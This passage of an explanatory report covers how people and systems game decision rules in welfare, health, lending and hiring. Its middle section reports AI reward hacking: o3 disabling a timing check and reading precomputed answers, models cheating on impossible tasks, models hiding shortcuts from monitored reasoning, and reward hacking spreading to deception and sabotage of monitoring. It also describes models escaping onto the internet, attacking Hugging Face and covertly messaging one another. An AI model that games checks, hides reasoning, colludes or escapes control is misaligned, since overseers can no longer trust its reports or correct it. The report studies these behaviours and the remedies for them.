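The earlier lending example shows that a stricter threshold can correct for gaming only while gaming remains fairly costly. When each extra point cost 0.1, the lender could correct for gaming by raising its threshold from 50 to 60. If a point costs 0.02, applicants can add 50 points, so the threshold has to be 100, the highest possible score. If a point costs any less, no threshold works, because some unqualified applicants can also reach 100.

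Applications have also become more numerous as they have become easier to write. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) describes a news organisation that advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours, many of which turned out to be suspect. This is only one employer's experience, but it illustrates why employers turn to software to sort applications.

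### Software that scores CVs and interviews

Such software may reward text that has lost its value. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that score applicants. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July, describes the method. For each of two roles, a technologist and a legal officer, the group created ten identical job adverts and ten identical candidates, and had each candidate apply to one advert. It then repeated the test with a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job description.

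The ChatGPT CVs included no employer or university names, yet they scored higher than the human ones on both platforms. The platforms also gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

The test involved two platforms and a handful of invented candidates, so it is weak evidence about how large the advantage is elsewhere. ChatGPT worked from the advert, so the platforms may have scored its CVs higher because they repeated the advert's words, not because AI wrote them. People could do this by hand before ChatGPT, but it took an evening for each application. The employer would still have to decide whether to interview someone whose CV doesn't say where they worked.

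Candidates have more room to invent answers in one-way video interviews, where they record responses to set questions without an interviewer. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports on a University of Georgia study of hundreds of online job seekers. Candidates who believed that an AI system would judge them admitted to exaggerating considerably more than those who expected a human, and an analysis of their videos supported their admissions. The university's account gives no figure for the increase.

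The AI system scored candidates who exaggerated as highly as candidates who truthfully described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerating candidates lower scores. The candidates who exaggerated had therefore guessed correctly that doing so was safer with the AI system, though many said they were only trying to cope with an unpredictable process.

One group of candidates learned in advance that the system would look at facial expressions, keywords and the sentiment of their answers, and which qualities it would rate. They behaved as authentically as candidates who expected a human. In Colombia, by contrast, the formula's release set off the manipulation. The difference may be that a Colombian official who knew the points for each answer could enter whatever produced a low enough score, while a candidate who knows that a system rates teamwork still has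 to talk convincingly about it. The candidates also had much less at stake than people who apply for the same job every month and compare notes, so the effect might not last.

### Who gamed the rules and how researchers found out

| Case | Who acted | What it cost them | What gave it away | Who lost out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's poverty score | Probably local officials, for the most part | Little, apart from the risk of exposure | Bunching at 47 and repeated answers | Poorer people who needed the same budget |
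| Medicare Advantage | Insurers and the doctors who treat their members | Staff time | Higher risk scores than similar patients in traditional Medicare | Taxpayers and people who pay Medicare premiums |
| Heart transplants | Doctors, in an unknown share of cases | Little, though the patient undergoes a procedure | A jump in device use after the rules changed | Patients with implanted pumps |
| Subprime mortgages | Lenders | Nothing, since they saved the cost of screening | An old model's errors on new loans | Investors, and probably borrowers who could not repay |
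| Hiring | Applicants | Almost nothing | Proposals that no longer predicted good work | Able applicants with honest applications |

Only in hiring was it clear that the people being assessed did most of the gaming. In the standard model of strategic classification, each person changes their own features and bears the effort of doing so. But a local official or an insurer can learn the formula once and apply it to thousands of people, so the effort per person can be tiny. Penalties aimed at applicants may also fall on the wrong people. Threatening families with a fine would not have deterred whoever entered 45,000 matching interviews in a day, because the families may never have known about it.

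Gaming a rule may put someone other than the person doing it at risk. When a doctor inserts a heart pump to move a patient up the transplant list, the patient takes the medical risk. The patient may be glad to take it, but a designer who considers only the downsides for the doctor will underestimate the harm.

Most of the table's entries on cost are inferred from the circumstances. None of these studies measured the cost of manipulation directly, unlike Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya. In some decisions, such as automated claim denials, insurers run the rule themselves rather than being subject to it.

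How to detect gaming depends largely on the form of the rule. Scores bunch when a rule has a sharp limit and people have fairly precise control over the score, as in Colombia, where the jump in scores is visible on a simple graph. Medicare instead pays more for each additional diagnosis, so MedPAC has to look for scores that are too high overall. It needs a comparison group to do this, and any difference between the groups other than coding can distort the estimate. This helps explain why experts still disagree about the size of Medicare's coding gap.

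The more convincing studies used records that people had no reason to manipulate. Camacho and Conover had household surveys, Rajan and colleagues had loans made before most lenders sold their loans, and Galdin and Silbert had proposals written before ChatGPT. The heart transplant studies have records from before the new rules, but those rules changed both which patients received hearts and what doctors stood to gain. An employer who installs CV-scoring software now can't collect a clean baseline, because many applicants already use AI to write their CVs.

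## Specification gaming by learning systems

In Colombia, officials who knew the scoring formula could enter whatever answers produced a low score. A computer system that learns by trial and error can find similar shortcuts on its own. AI researchers call this *specification gaming*. The system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it but not the one they intended.

### Gaming, tampering and error

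Suppose a lender trains a system to handle complaints and scores it by the share of complaints it closes within a day. If the system learns to close complaints without solving them, it is *reward hacking*, the kind of specification gaming that exploits a training signal. If it learns to change the dates in the complaints database, it is *tampering* with the reward, because it alters the measurement itself. If it closes a complaint because it misread the customer's letter, it has made an ordinary error.

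Researchers often use "reward hacking" for any kind of cheating on a task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses the term this way, but cautions that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, does not reward them for their scores. Cheating on METR's tests is evidence that a model learned to cheat in training, where a higher score changed its future behaviour.

Gaming can be hard to distinguish from error. In one of METR's programming tasks, the model under test often tried to read a file of answers that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, even though they could not succeed, because training might have instilled the habit. In another task, models used forbidden operations that the scoring program sometimes missed. METR left these runs out of its count because the models might have lost track of the instructions.

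One way to tell gaming from an honest mistake is to change what the model believes about the grader, since an honest mistake should not depend on who is checking. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro games tasks more or less often depending on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points.

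The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what the system takes advantage of. The simplest exploits use surface features, such as long or flattering answers. Others use a shortcut in the reasoning, such as guessing the correct answer and making up a derivation. A system can also exploit the biases of the person or program that judges it, or interfere with the tests, logs and tools around the task.

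### How training finds an exploit nobody intended

In a classic example, a learning system playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners was supposed to finish the race but ended up speeding in circles to collect power-ups. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the example from a collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020. METR points out that this early system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

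An example with invented numbers shows how such a habit can grow. Suppose the boat earns 50 points a minute if it follows the course and 60 if it circles. At first it steers almost at random, and in one run out of 100 it happens to turn back and collect the same power-ups again. The training program compares the scores and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the higher-scoring movements more likely.

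If each round of training makes a strategy more common in proportion to its score, the odds of circling grow by a fifth every round. Circling rises from 1% of runs to about half after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. By then the boat almost never reaches the finish line, so the program collects hardly any data on finishing.

This process requires the boat to find the exploit by chance at least once. A modern language model can also find an exploit by reading the scoring program and reasoning about what would satisfy it. Rogero cites a benchmark study by Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning.

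### Reward models

Designers sometimes replace a crude score with human judgement, but human judgement is also a proxy. In another early example Rogero describes, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, and a human observer mistook this for a grasp.

People are also too slow to rate the huge number of answers that a language model produces in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. It gives every answer a score, r, and a common assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

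1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Developers can then use the scores for *reinforcement learning*, where they repeatedly adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers, or for *best-of-n sampling*, where they generate n answers from the unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score.

A small bias in a reward model can have visible effects. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built one to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. It happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained on it mentioned them more. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train newer models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

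### The over-optimisation curve

To find out when a higher score stops meaning a better answer, researchers would need human ratings at every stage of training, which is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the target. This model had 6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

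The gold model compared pairs of answers and produced 100,000 labels. The researchers used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the proxies and used the gold model to check the results.

They measured optimisation by how far a model's behaviour had moved from where it started. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, and found that the gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

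Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends back down. Both depend on the reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are not values from the experiment, the peak is at d = 2.5 and its height is 1.25.

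| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and the gold score declines slowly after its peak. But where it peaks depends strongly on β. If β were 0.4, the gold score would peak at about 12 answers instead of 1,400.

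Reinforcement learning can push a model much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gold score of 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4. Someone watching only the proxy score would tend to see it keep rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. This last result is tentative because the researchers tried only two sizes of language model.

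A proxy that is just the target plus normally distributed noise, like the employer's test, would never produce this fall. Gao and colleagues think the extremal mechanism is mainly responsible. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The main limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of a person. It measures the gap between two reward models, but real training has a further gap between the labels people give and what they want, so the experiment may understate the problem.

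### What researchers have learned since

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons, but this does not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

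Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the achievable improvement. With few comparisons, the reward model can't distinguish the best answers from the merely good ones, so a larger K adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. When K is small, extra comparisons don't help. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

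Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of diminishing returns but weak evidence for the exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human preferences.

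### Language models as judges

Developers can save more time and money by letting a language model make the comparisons. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that the system is then trained toward one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and stylistic preferences. Programs that check answers, such as tests of computer code, don't depend on stylistic preferences, but they check only the result, so a valid proof and a made-up argument get the same score if they reach the same answer.

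Language models are fairly good at detecting other models' cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting it in programming tasks and checked them against human reviewers. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. METR had more mixed results with a cruder judge. In one set of runs, it caught four of the five known cases of reward hacking, and a search for suspiciously high scores caught three. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to review what they flagged.

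A judge that detects fabricated answers well may still fail as a training signal. If it catches 95% of them, it rewards the other 5%, and training makes whatever earns a reward more common. Rogero cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, on what a model does when a grader rewards something other than what the people it represents want. The model, o3, mostly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew during training.

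### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

METR found some inventive exploits when it tested o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote a program that searched for the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled the step that let the software measure its running time, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

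The frequency of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, which covers AI research. Overall, it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder.

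Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one RE-Bench task. It planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 16 of 20 when METR added "Please do not cheat." It planned to cheat in 19 of 20 runs when METR asked it to use only the methods the designer intended, and in 14 of 20 when METR asked it not to reward hack. With only 20 runs per prompt, chance could explain these differences. When METR described one of o3's cheating plans to it and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times.

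METR knows of only one similar case among the human testers, whom it paid more for higher scores. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

Newer models also cheat, and the table includes figures for three from Anthropic. Rogero reports figures for Claude Opus 4.8 Max from Cursor, a programming software company, and METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode. The figures for impossible problems come from *Reward Hacking*, notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody can solve these problems honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated.

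| Model | Task | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST | Reward hacking | 0.7% of runs |
| o3 | One RE-Bench task | Planning to cheat | 80% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | Attempting to cheat | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Cheating | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Cheating | 37.5% |
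| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Looking up a known solution | 63% of successful runs |

These rates don't form a trend, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. A model can't succeed honestly at an impossible problem, which probably raises the rate. Any cheating that goes undetected lowers the measured rate.

Cheating has also made capabilities harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR normally reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI had the right to review METR's summary before publication, but METR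 says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

In its report on the model, which R&D World quotes, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, OpenAI shifted its emphasis to the limits of such tests, warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

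The most serious case in Rogero's overview happened in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. The models had already spent more than two months exploiting an internal OpenAI system to pass messages to one another. OpenAI discovered this after a crash, closed the loopholes and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate.

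It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models. A benchmark called ImpossibleBench found the same, except for the Claude models, but another, SpecBench, suggested that more capable models cheat less often. There is stronger evidence that models' methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

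In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to reward hack in training by cheating on programming tests. They found that the models then also deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training.

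The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model is a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules. The model has a chance to invent a violation. Across all the tests, models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than models that had not.

This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to Anthropic's models. It does not show how often the effect occurs in ordinary training, where developers don't supply hints and most tests accept a correct answer. The situations were also fictional, and another language model judged the results.

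### Remedies and their measured effects

**KL penalties and early stopping.** Kwa and colleagues showed theoretically that a KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, may not help if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model but did not measurably improve the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

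Stopping early prevents the decline if the developer knows where the peak is. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, a developer who stops at 100 answers gets a gold score of 1.18 out of a possible 1.25, so stopping before the peak loses little. But a real developer has no gold model to find the peak with. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't need one, but it lost some of the reward in their simulations.

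Developers can train an *ensemble* of reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. If each of three models overrates one bad answer in 100 and their errors are unrelated, all three will overrate only one bad answer in a million. But models trained on the same comparisons may all favor longer answers, and then even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

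**Fresh feedback.** Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers collected new comparisons during training and built a new reward model each time. If a model covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, its gold score should rise by

βd log k

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two stages would raise the gold score from 1.36 to about 2.3. This large gain is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first was at the start, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

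The most direct remedy is to fix the loophole. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that trained on a corrected version of the tests did not show the increase in misbehaviour. Closing every loophole in advance is harder. When the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their AI agents tried other commands to get around the block.

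Asking a model not to cheat seems to work better with some newer models than it did with o3. On the impossible coding problems, the instruction lowered Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

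Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, can limit other kinds of misbehavior. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't learn to do so against instructions, which may be why the cheating doesn't lead to wider misbehavior. In their experiment, Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat, but they cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

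The permission seems to work only when it is part of the training task. Jose and Stastny also tried training a model beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents.

A developer can have an AI judge lower the reward whenever it detects cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the judge misses. Rogero cites work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which models under this kind of pressure kept cheating but hid it in their written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reports that when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts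 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

METR therefore suggests that developers use the judge to find loopholes they can then close, instead of using it to punish the model. The judge's verdicts then don't affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to evade the judge.

### From coding tasks to credit, care and hiring

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, and most of the measured cheating involves code. A credit model fitted to a fixed set of old loan records can't reward hack in the same way, but it can still meet its objective through a shortcut.

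Zech and colleagues (2018), whom Rogero cites, studied models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. This made them more accurate on familiar data, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking, although the models learned from a fixed set of labelled scans. They were research models, and no patient's treatment depended on them, but a hospital that tested such a model only on its own past scans might not notice the fault.

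The boat example applies more directly to systems that learn from the results of their own actions, such as the earlier lending system that drifts towards customers who pay late. Such a system would only need to find the pattern by chance, as the boat did. A system that stops learning before the lender starts using it can't find new shortcuts, but it keeps any it has already learned.

Best-of-n selection can also happen outside training. An applicant who has a language model draft 100 CVs and submits the one a screening program rates highest is selecting for the program's errors as well as for a good CV.

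A lender or hospital might also use a language model as an agent, for example to work through a queue of claims. METR's tests suggest that a model that learned to cheat in training could continue to do so in a job where it earns no reward. In one test, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even after METR told it that its work would help scientists study Alzheimer's disease. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that o3 may have recognised this. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, examined records of real people working with coding agents. According to Rogero, the agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the records contained severe cases.

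These rates cannot be used to estimate how often systems would cheat in lending or health care. A claims agent normally could not read the program that scores it, which may make cheating less likely than on RE-Bench. But the cheating would also be harder to notice. METR considered o3's cheating relatively harmless, partly because the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways. A letter that refuses a claim for an invented reason looks like any other refusal, and the person who receives it may not know enough to appeal.

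## Decision rules designed to withstand manipulation

When every applicant could inflate a score by the same 10 points, the lender in the earlier example restored its accuracy by raising its threshold by 10. A *strategy-robust rule* extends this idea to formulas that can have many features. The decision-maker estimates how people will respond to each rule it might adopt, and fits the rule to the data it expects after they respond.

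### Fitting the rule to shifted data

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, work out the method for linear rules. Suppose a lender sets each applicant's credit limit, in dollars, at

limit = α + βx

where x is the number of calls she makes in a week and β is the weight on each call. With nothing to gain, she would make z calls. Changing that number costs her (c/2)(x − z)², so each extra call is more trouble than the last. If a dollar of credit is worth a dollar to her, she chooses x to maximise

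α + βx − (c/2)(x − z)²

One more call always brings β dollars, and after x − z extra calls the next one costs her about c(x − z). She stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = z + β/c

Her behaviour shifts by the weight divided by the cost. Let y be the limit that the lender would set if it knew how creditworthy she was. An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − βz)². The strategy-robust rule minimises the average of

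(y − α − β(z + β/c))²

If everyone has the same c, gaming raises every limit by the same β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 0.5, each applicant makes four extra calls and gains $8. The lender can subtract $8 from α to restore the limits it would have set if nobody had gamed the rule. Each applicant has still wasted $4 worth of effort.

Unequal costs do more damage. Suppose c is 0.25 for half the applicants and 1 for the rest. The first group makes eight extra calls and gains $16, while the second makes two and gains $4. If the lender subtracts the average, $10, it gives the first group $6 too much and the second $6 too little. When costs are unrelated to creditworthiness, this adds an average squared error of

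β⁴ × Var(1/c)

which is 16 × 2.25 = 36 here. Halving the weight would cut this error to a sixteenth, but it would also throw away information about who deserves credit. Suppose that in clean data the right limit rises by $2 per call, and that the natural number of calls has a standard deviation of 5.

| Weight on each call | Squared error from underusing calls | Squared error from unequal gaming | Total |
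|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 2.3 | 27.3 |
| 1.45 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The best weight is about 1.45, roughly a quarter below the weight that clean data support. The same calculation produced the optimal weight of 0.59 in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Manipulation can sometimes justify raising a feature's weight instead of lowering it. If better borrowers also find it easier to raise their call counts, gaming carries information, as in Spence's model, and the best weight may go up. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, find another exception when manipulation is all or nothing. Suppose borrowers can manipulate a feature only by parking a fixed sum in an account before applying. If only some do this, the lender can't tell which ones did. When the feature already deserves a high weight, the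 lender may do best to raise it further, until everyone parks the money, and then subtract the same amount from every score. This restores the lender's accuracy, but every borrower bears the cost of parking the money.

When a decision rule uses several features, a strategy-robust version puts more weight on those that are hard to manipulate. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. The strategy-robust rule had a squared error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 once people responded. They chose the settings to show how much harm manipulation can do, so the size of the gap is not typical.

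*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that, in its model, for any non-linear decision rule, some linear rule gives the decision-maker at least as good a guarantee. However, finding the best linear rule is generally NP-hard.

### What ordinary penalties already do

Many lenders already shrink their weights for another reason, which is to make models with many features less likely to fit chance patterns in their training data. *Ridge* regression caps the sum of the squared weights at some number t. *Lasso* caps the sum of their absolute values instead, which usually sets some weights to exactly zero.

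Hennessy and Goodhart, the second of whom is the Goodhart of Goodhart's law, show that these limits also restrain gaming. Suppose the cost of manipulation is quadratic, with the same c for every person and feature. Each weight βⱼ then inflates the prediction by βⱼ²/c. If the squared weights add up to t, the total is

t/c

so tightening the ridge limit reduces the inflation in proportion. Lasso corresponds to costs that are extremely steep, where people can change each feature by one unit almost for free but can't afford to go further. Everyone then moves every feature by one unit, and the prediction rises by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the quantity that lasso limits.

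They regard penalties as only a rough remedy, because a lender that knows the costs can remove the inflation directly. If costs depend on the absolute size of a change, the lender lowers the intercept, as in the $8 example. If they depend on the percentage change, the lender lowers the weights. Suppose clean data support a weight of 1.2 on income and c is 5. If the lender announces a weight of 1, every applicant overstates her income by a fifth, so the overstated income times 1 equals the true income times 1.2.

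This correction is exact because everyone in the model faces the same known costs of manipulation. But a statistician who cares only about accuracy chooses a weaker ridge penalty than a planner who also counts those costs, and people still waste resources on manipulation that gains them nothing.

Ordinary regularization penalties are a poor substitute for measuring how hard each feature is to manipulate when some features are much easier to manipulate than others. Björkegren and colleagues simulated two features, and the more predictive one was also far easier to manipulate. As they increased the lasso penalty, the model dropped the feature that was harder to manipulate first, because lasso selects features only by how well they predict in unmanipulated data.

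### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method with 1,557 smartphone owners enrolled at the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and which apps they opened. The researchers modelled the app on those of digital lenders but could not make real loans because of financial regulations, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

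In the first stage, the researchers measured costs. In some weeks they gave participants a flat payment to observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few payments were negative. Because the offers were random, any difference in behaviour showed how strongly people respond to a given weight. The last column of the table applies the formula β/c to the estimated costs.

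| Behaviour | Estimated c | Expected weekly change if the app pays 1 cent for each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |

Measures that depend on a whole week's behaviour, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were even harder to change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th, but participants who called themselves technically skilled had only a 9% advantage on average. The researchers therefore couldn't observe most of the variation in gaming ability, and a decision rule should give a behaviour less weight when that is the case.

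In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the participant was a certain type of person, such as a high earner or someone with an above-average intelligence score. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard lasso rule or a strategy-robust one. They also randomised whether participants saw only the target or the full formula, with a calculator showing how much they would earn by behaving differently.

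For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per call made, subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The strategy-robust rule reduced the weight on calls only to 0.54 cents, but cut the weight on texts sent to 0.11 cents. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

The next table gives the results across all the targets, with standard errors in brackets. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid if it had known the truth about her.

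| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

The standard rule performed 23% worse when disclosed than when hidden (standard error 5.9 percentage points). A disclosed strategy-robust rule performed only 9.3% worse than the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points), and about 11% worse than its own hidden version. Among disclosed rules, the strategy-robust ones had an 11% smaller error than the standard ones (p = 0.021).

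Among participants who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated effects were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% among those who saw only the target. Many participants in that second group were therefore guessing wrongly.

A further check supports the reasoning behind the smaller weights. The researchers compared how well different models of behaviour could have predicted which disclosed rules would perform badly. A model in which everyone with the same technical skills had the same gaming ability did no better than one in which nobody responded to the rules. Allowing for hidden differences in ability made the predictions much more accurate.

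### How far the Kenyan result reaches

The experiment is the strongest evidence that a strategy-robust rule can work on real people, but the underlying predictions were weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, partly because the participants were fairly similar and the app recorded their phone use for a short time. For income alone, the disclosed strategy-robust rule did better by $0.19, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

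Each rule used at most three features, so people could read it on a small screen. Commercial lenders may use hundreds, in models with formulas too complex to show an applicant in a sentence. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would be larger or smaller for such models.

The rewards were small sums of cash. The average payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80, but participants didn't have to repay it. Someone trying to qualify for a mortgage has much more to gain and more time to learn what works.

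The choice of targets probably favoured the new method. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they selected targets partly because the standard and strategy-robust rules for them differed enough. Such targets are likely to be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen ones.

The difficulty of manipulating a signal can also change after a lender has measured it. A cheaper bundle of text messages or an app that places calls automatically would make manipulation easier, as ChatGPT did for writing cover letters, and the Kenyan estimates would then be obsolete. Estimates from ordinary users also don't cover organised fraud. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

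Small errors in the estimates may matter less. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, but it correctly ranked them as the riskier choice. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are especially easy to game, which may not require precise estimates.

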